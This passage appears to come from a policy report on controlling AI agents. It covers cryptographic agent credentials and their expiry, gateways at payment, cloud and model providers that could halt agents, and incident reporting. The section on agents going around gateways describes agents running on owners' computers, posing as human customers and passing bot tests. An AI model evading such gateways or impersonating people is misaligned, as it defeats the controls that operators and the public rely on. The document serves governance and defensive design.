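The technology to identify AI agents already exists. An agent's software can attach to each request a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check. Web Bot Auth does this for visits to websites. An issuer can also sign a credential stating which company an agent acts for, but as of August 2026 no widely trusted organisation issued such credentials to agents in general. Companies that run agent platforms can identify their own agents but have no commercial reason to identify anyone else's.

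Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free, automatic certificates for encrypted connections. But a certificate shows only that somebody controls a web address, not that they are honest or can pay damages. A marketplace could also require each owner to register and leave a deposit. If the deposit were $1,000, an attacker who wanted 1,000 identities would have to put up $1 million, though honest small businesses would find it a burden too.

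Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because the issuer cannot notify everyone who might rely on it. Issuers therefore make credentials expire quickly. A 24-hour credential stolen at a random moment works for another 12 hours on average, and a one-hour credential for another 30 minutes. But a million agents with one-hour credentials need 24 million renewals a day, and they all lose access if the issuer is down for more than an hour.

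The AWS outage is a real example of this danger. Credentials on some machines in Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, expired without renewal. Automation began replacing the machines but could not start new ones. AWS restored the last affected customers more than a day after it had fixed the database. An issuer could let existing credentials last longer during an outage, but stolen ones would also stay usable for longer.

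A separate objection is that identifiers can reduce privacy. If a person's shopping agent shows every seller the same identifier, the sellers can combine their records of what that person buys. The issuer could instead give the owner a different identifier for each marketplace. One marketplace could still apply a single cap to all the owner's agents, but two marketplaces could not easily tell which customers they share. This protects privacy but gives up a cap across marketplaces. An agent can also prove a specific claim, such as that its owner has enough money for a purchase, without revealing the owner's bank balance.

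### Gateways at payment, cloud and model providers

A few kinds of company already provide services that many agents need, so they could act as gateways where no common authority exists.

| Gateway | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment provider | Purchases by agents it can recognise | Deleted records, and agents that pose as people |
| Cloud provider | The machines that agents run on | Agents on their owners' computers |
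| Model provider | Replies from its own models | Open models that run elsewhere |

Payment companies have gone furthest in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay began operating in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two large banks, CBA and Westpac. The seller, the seller's bank and the buyer's bank can all see that an agent made the purchase. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Marking payments this way would make it possible to halt agents' purchases while people keep using their cards, though the companies have not announced such a halt.

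Gateways would give their owners a lot of power. A model provider that also sells shopping agents could cut off a rival's agent and call it a safety measure. One provider's faulty alarm might also stop thousands of businesses at once. A law could let gateway owners impose a short emergency halt but require independent approval to extend it, and give anyone affected a quick appeal. The law would also have to settle who pays for interrupted business. Reid and colleagues find it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across many platforms. Without protection, a careful operator may hesitate until the harm has spread.

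### Agents that go around the gateways

Anyone can run an open model on their own computer, where a model provider cannot switch it off. Sellers could refuse agents without identifiers, but an agent can pose as a human customer, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests websites use to tell people from programs.

Gateways do not need to reach every agent to stop an accidental cascade. Suppose each failing agent would normally cause R others to fail, and gateways block all the harmful messages that pass through them. If a fraction *u* of messages goes around the gateways, each failure causes R × *u* more. The cascade tends to die out when:

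u < 1/R

Gateways can miss up to a quarter of the messages if R is 4, but less than 5% if R is 20, as in the earlier example of a staged rollout.

This reasoning does not apply to attackers, who will choose whichever route has no gateway. The owners of the targets therefore need their own protection. A bank, for example, can check every withdrawal, whether the request comes from a person, an identified agent or an unknown program.

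### Shared incident reports

Operators of gateways and marketplaces also need to learn what has gone wrong elsewhere. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor mostly record harms that are already public. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for the subtler failures that companies discover internally and have a reason to keep quiet.

Two existing models could fill the gap. AWS promises to publish an account of the causes of a major failure and its response, and to keep it available for at least five years. This is quick, but the company investigates itself. Under European law, the affected operators do not control the investigation of a large blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* explains that the investigating panel had 49 members from grid operators and regulators, and that experts from two unaffected operators led it. The panel had no role in assigning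 liability, which may make companies more willing to provide information.

The panel took almost 11 months to complete its final report, but it published the sequence of events after about five, before it had finished analysing the causes. Investigators of AI agent failures could likewise warn other deployers within days about how a failure unfolded, while experts continued to look for the reasons.
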